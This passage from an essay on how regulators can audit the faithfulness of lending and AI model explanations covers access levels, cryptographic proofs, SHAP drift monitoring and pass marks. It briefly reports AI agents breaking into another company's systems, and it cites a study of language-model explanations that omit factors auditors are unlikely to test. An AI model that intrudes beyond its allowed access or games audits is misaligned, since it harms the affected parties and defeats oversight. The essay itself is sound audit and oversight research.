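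The regulator should instead compare the residual with every field the surrogate leaves out. In the lending example, the residual averages −1.8 among users of the product and +0.45 among everyone else. A small decision tree trained to predict the residual from the full application would find this split quickly. For images and text, people can examine the cases with the largest residuals, and they can use a crosscoder to look for features that are new to a language model.

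A pattern in the residual suggests that the model uses the product as a factor, but doesn't prove it. Users of the product may differ from other applicants in some other way that affects their scores, so the regulator should confirm the finding by changing only whether an applicant uses the product and checking whether the score changes.

### What each level of access can establish

A firm could show people explanations that do not describe its deployed model. How well a regulator can rule this out depends on what it can examine.

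| The regulator has | It can establish | It can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations | Whether explanations contradict other decisions | Which factors caused a decision |
| Queries to the model | How the output responds to any change the regulator tries | That no untested change matters |
| Weights and training records | Which fields and internal features might matter, and what changed in an update | The effect on decisions, unless it also runs the model |

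A regulator that has only the model's decisions and explanations can look for contradictions between them. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines two checks. The first is whether people who receive the same explanation also receive the same decision. The second is whether everyone to whom an explanation applies receives the same decision. If a lender refuses one applicant because of her income and debt but approves another with identical figures, the explanation is missing something, but the regulator still doesn't know what. These checks also need a lot of data. Measuring agreement to within five percentage points, with 90 percent confidence, takes about 600 people with the same explanation.

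*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a simple rule together with the region around a case where the rule applies. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, so it can check a rule only if other cases in the sample fall in the same region. The auditor therefore needs more cases as regions shrink, roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of all cases that a region contains.

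They construct an example in which any linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or applies to a region containing at most $3^{1-d}$ of all cases, where $d$ is the number of fields. With 20 fields, that is less than one case in a billion. The example is deliberately difficult, and they think simple rules about a few fields could be practical to audit. Their framework also doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't define a region. But they seem right to conclude that customers comparing letters can't generally verify explanations, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

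Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that a meaningful audit requires at least the ability to query the model, because the same training data or method can produce models that behave differently. Queries test the model that makes the decisions. They also let the auditor test situations that haven't arisen, and the same test still works if the firm replaces its model with a different kind.

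The procedure takes a large but reasonable number of queries. Running 299 applications unchanged, then again with each of 20 fields changed one at a time, takes 6,279 queries. Changing all 190 pairs of fields as well brings the total to 63,089. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends generous query limits as part of the minimum access for auditors of leading AI companies, and lenders' regulators would need the same. Regulators should also see the model's score, since they can't calculate a residual from approvals and refusals alone.

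However, queries can't prove that an auditor has found every important factor. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a model without further assumptions. An auditor who has the model's weights can look directly for factors that haven't yet affected its decisions. If a payments model is a set of decision trees, for example, the auditor can see a rule about currency even if every past payment was in sterling.

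Neural networks are harder to read, but their internal activity can still be informative. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is better evidence against pandering than a set of even-handed answers. If a classifier can tell, the model may still not pander, because a model can represent a fact without using it. Training records also show which fields and customers the firm added, which helps the regulator choose which designed cases to try first.

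Firms worry that this access will expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the firm's offices, or run their own analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model's layers helps an auditor. They trained neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how many of the audited model's layers it could see. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access did when the auditors estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, but access was decisive when they had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response.

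Neither task involves explanations, and the audited models were small in both. But intervention tests also measure how outputs depend on inputs, so queries may be enough when the regulator knows that the answers come from the deployed model. If the regulator doubts this, it has a strong reason to ask for more than query access.

Outside auditors don't always get even minimum access. According to Goyal and colleagues, the outside investigators had six days and seven agreed questions after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. They could not query the main model involved.

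### Proving that an explanation came from a particular model

A refused applicant has no access to the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to give her some assurance while keeping the model secret. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the bank can't later substitute other weights that match it.

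With each decision, the bank then sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant confirm that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed model, without learning the model's weights. LIME relies on random variations of her application, so the bank and the applicant each contribute a random number to generate them, which prevents either from controlling which variations are used. To save time, the proof shows only that LIME's formula is very close to the best possible one, rather than repeating the whole calculation that fits it.

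Yadav and colleagues measured how much computation was needed on a server with 64 processors. BorderLIME, the second method in the table, searches for the nearest point where the model's decision changes, then explains the model there.

| Method | Time to create a proof | Time to check it | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |

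The slowest version of standard LIME took about 1.5 minutes. At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 refusals would take the server 195 hours, which would be feasible for a bank. But the neural networks in these tests had only two layers of 16 units, and the other models had five or six decision trees, so the experiments don't show how long proofs would take for a large model.

A valid proof shows that the bank ran the stated procedure on the committed model, but not that the procedure has terms for all the factors the model uses. If the bank's version of LIME has no term for the instalment product, the proof will be valid and the letter will still give debt as the reason. Yadav and colleagues describe their work as complementary to making explanations faithful.

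Commitments would still help with the first step of the procedure. The bank would have to publish a new commitment whenever it retrained the model, so the regulator would have a record of every update and could confirm that the version it tested is the one making decisions.

Later work extends proofs to other parts of the process. *ZKBoost* (2026) lets a firm prove that it trained an XGBoost-type model on a particular dataset, which *ExpProof* does not cover. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves how much each piece of training data is worth to a model, not which factors decided a case.

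### Watching for changes between tests

A regulator also needs to know when the inputs have shifted enough to justify a new test. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose monitoring the explanations. They compute SHAP values for a reference set of cases and for new cases, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart using only those values. If its AUC is about 0.5, the classifier does no better than chance, and the explanations have not noticeably changed. If the AUC is higher, the classifier's weights indicate which features changed.

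In one experiment, the model had learned to multiply two inputs, and the researchers raised the correlation between them from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each input separately detected no change, but the distributions of SHAP values clearly differed. In another experiment, the researchers shifted an input that the model didn't use. A test on the inputs detected the shift, but the SHAP values stayed the same, so monitoring SHAP values instead of inputs would have avoided a false alarm.

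Another test of the method used US survey data and a model trained on 2014 data from California to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes. Of the 2018 data, California's was the hardest to tell apart from the original data and Puerto Rico's was the easiest. Citizenship status contributed most to the difference for Puerto Rico.

Monitoring SHAP values for changes is a good way to decide when to test, but an alarm doesn't mean that explanations have become unfaithful, because SHAP values should change when different factors start to drive decisions. With enough cases, monitoring will also detect changes too small to matter, so the regulator should set a minimum size for the change as well as a level of statistical significance.

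The more serious problem is a missed alarm. SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average, so a change in the distribution of outputs has to appear somewhere among them. If a surrogate is missing a term, the change may not appear in its items. Suppose the lender keeps the old surrogate, $2 \times \text{income} - \text{debt}$, and monitors its two items. When a fifth of applicants start to use the instalment product, their scores fall by 3, but the distributions of income and debt stay the same. The items therefore don't change, and the AUC stays at 0.5.

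The lender can fix this by also monitoring the residual, which used to be zero for everyone and is now −3 for a fifth of applicants. A classifier can identify those applicants as new but does no better than chance on the rest, so its AUC rises to $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. SHAP values for every input field would also reveal the change if the product is one of the fields, but monitoring only the reasons printed in refusal letters might miss it.

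### Who should choose the designed cases

The lender knows which fields it added and which new customers it serves, but it has little incentive to look for factors that would embarrass it. The regulator has that incentive but knows less about the system. The lender should therefore supply a list of changes and its own test results, and the regulator should repeat some of those tests and add others. Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, recommend a similar division of work for AI systems in general, with outside auditors verifying internal results and considering uses the developers may not have tested.

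The regulator should choose some test cases independently of the factors that an explanation names. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies an auditor who can make only a few checks and chooses them from the factors that the explanation names. Leaving a factor out can then be an advantage, because nobody will test it. Reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen independently of the explanation removes this incentive without increasing the total number of checks. Experiments with five language models were consistent with this theory.

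Testing a small share may be enough to change incentives, but it can easily miss a particular factor. If the regulator picks one of 20 fields at random for each of ten checks, it has a 40 percent chance of testing the instalment product at least once. With 50 checks, the chance is 92 percent. A better approach is to test every field after a major update and use random checks in between.

Rules that favour historical data would make it harder to test explanations. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, as Cen and Alur describe it, requires bias audits to use historical data and allows test data only if there isn't enough historical data. A similar rule for explanations would exclude the cases most likely to reveal a dormant factor.

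### What pass mark is defensible

Before setting a pass mark, the regulator has to define what counts as a failure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that existing criteria can disagree about the same explanation. They differ on what the explanation claims, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. The regulator should decide these points before it sees any results, or the lender could argue for whichever criterion it passes.

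A refusal letter can sensibly be counted as a failure if it omits a factor that mattered at least as much as one it lists. The regulator should count these failures instead of averaging a faithfulness score. As Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg observe, a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

The pass mark also depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the regulator tolerates failures in 1 percent of letters, tests 299 letters and requires 95 percent confidence. If the lender has to prove that it meets the standard, it can't have any failures. If the regulator has to prove that the lender doesn't meet the standard, it has to find at least seven. With one to six failures, neither can prove its case, so whoever has the burden of proof loses.

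Cen and Alur point out that a firm that gets the benefit of the doubt has a reason to disclose as little evidence as possible. The burden of proof should therefore be on the lender, which can run extra tests cheaply and already has a duty to give accurate reasons.

However, careful lenders can fail a test that allows no failures. A lender whose letters fail only 0.1 percent of the time has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 299 tests. If the regulator instead tests 473 letters and allows one failure, it has the same 95 percent confidence that a passing lender meets the 1 percent standard, but the careful lender's chance of failing drops to 8 percent.

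Repeated testing makes it more likely that at least one bad version will pass. If a lender updates its model every month and 1 percent of each version's letters would fail, the chance that at least one of 12 versions passes a 299-letter test with no failures is 46 percent. Testing 459 letters a month lowers that chance to 11 percent. The regulator should also draw new cases each time, since a lender could otherwise adjust its explanations to fit the old cases.

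The designed cases shouldn't have a percentage limit. If adding the instalment product turns approvals into refusals and the letters don't mention it, the lender should have to correct the letters even if few customers use the product. The 1 percent limit is a guide to when the regulator should step in, and doesn't entitle the lender to send false reasons to 1 percent of applicants.
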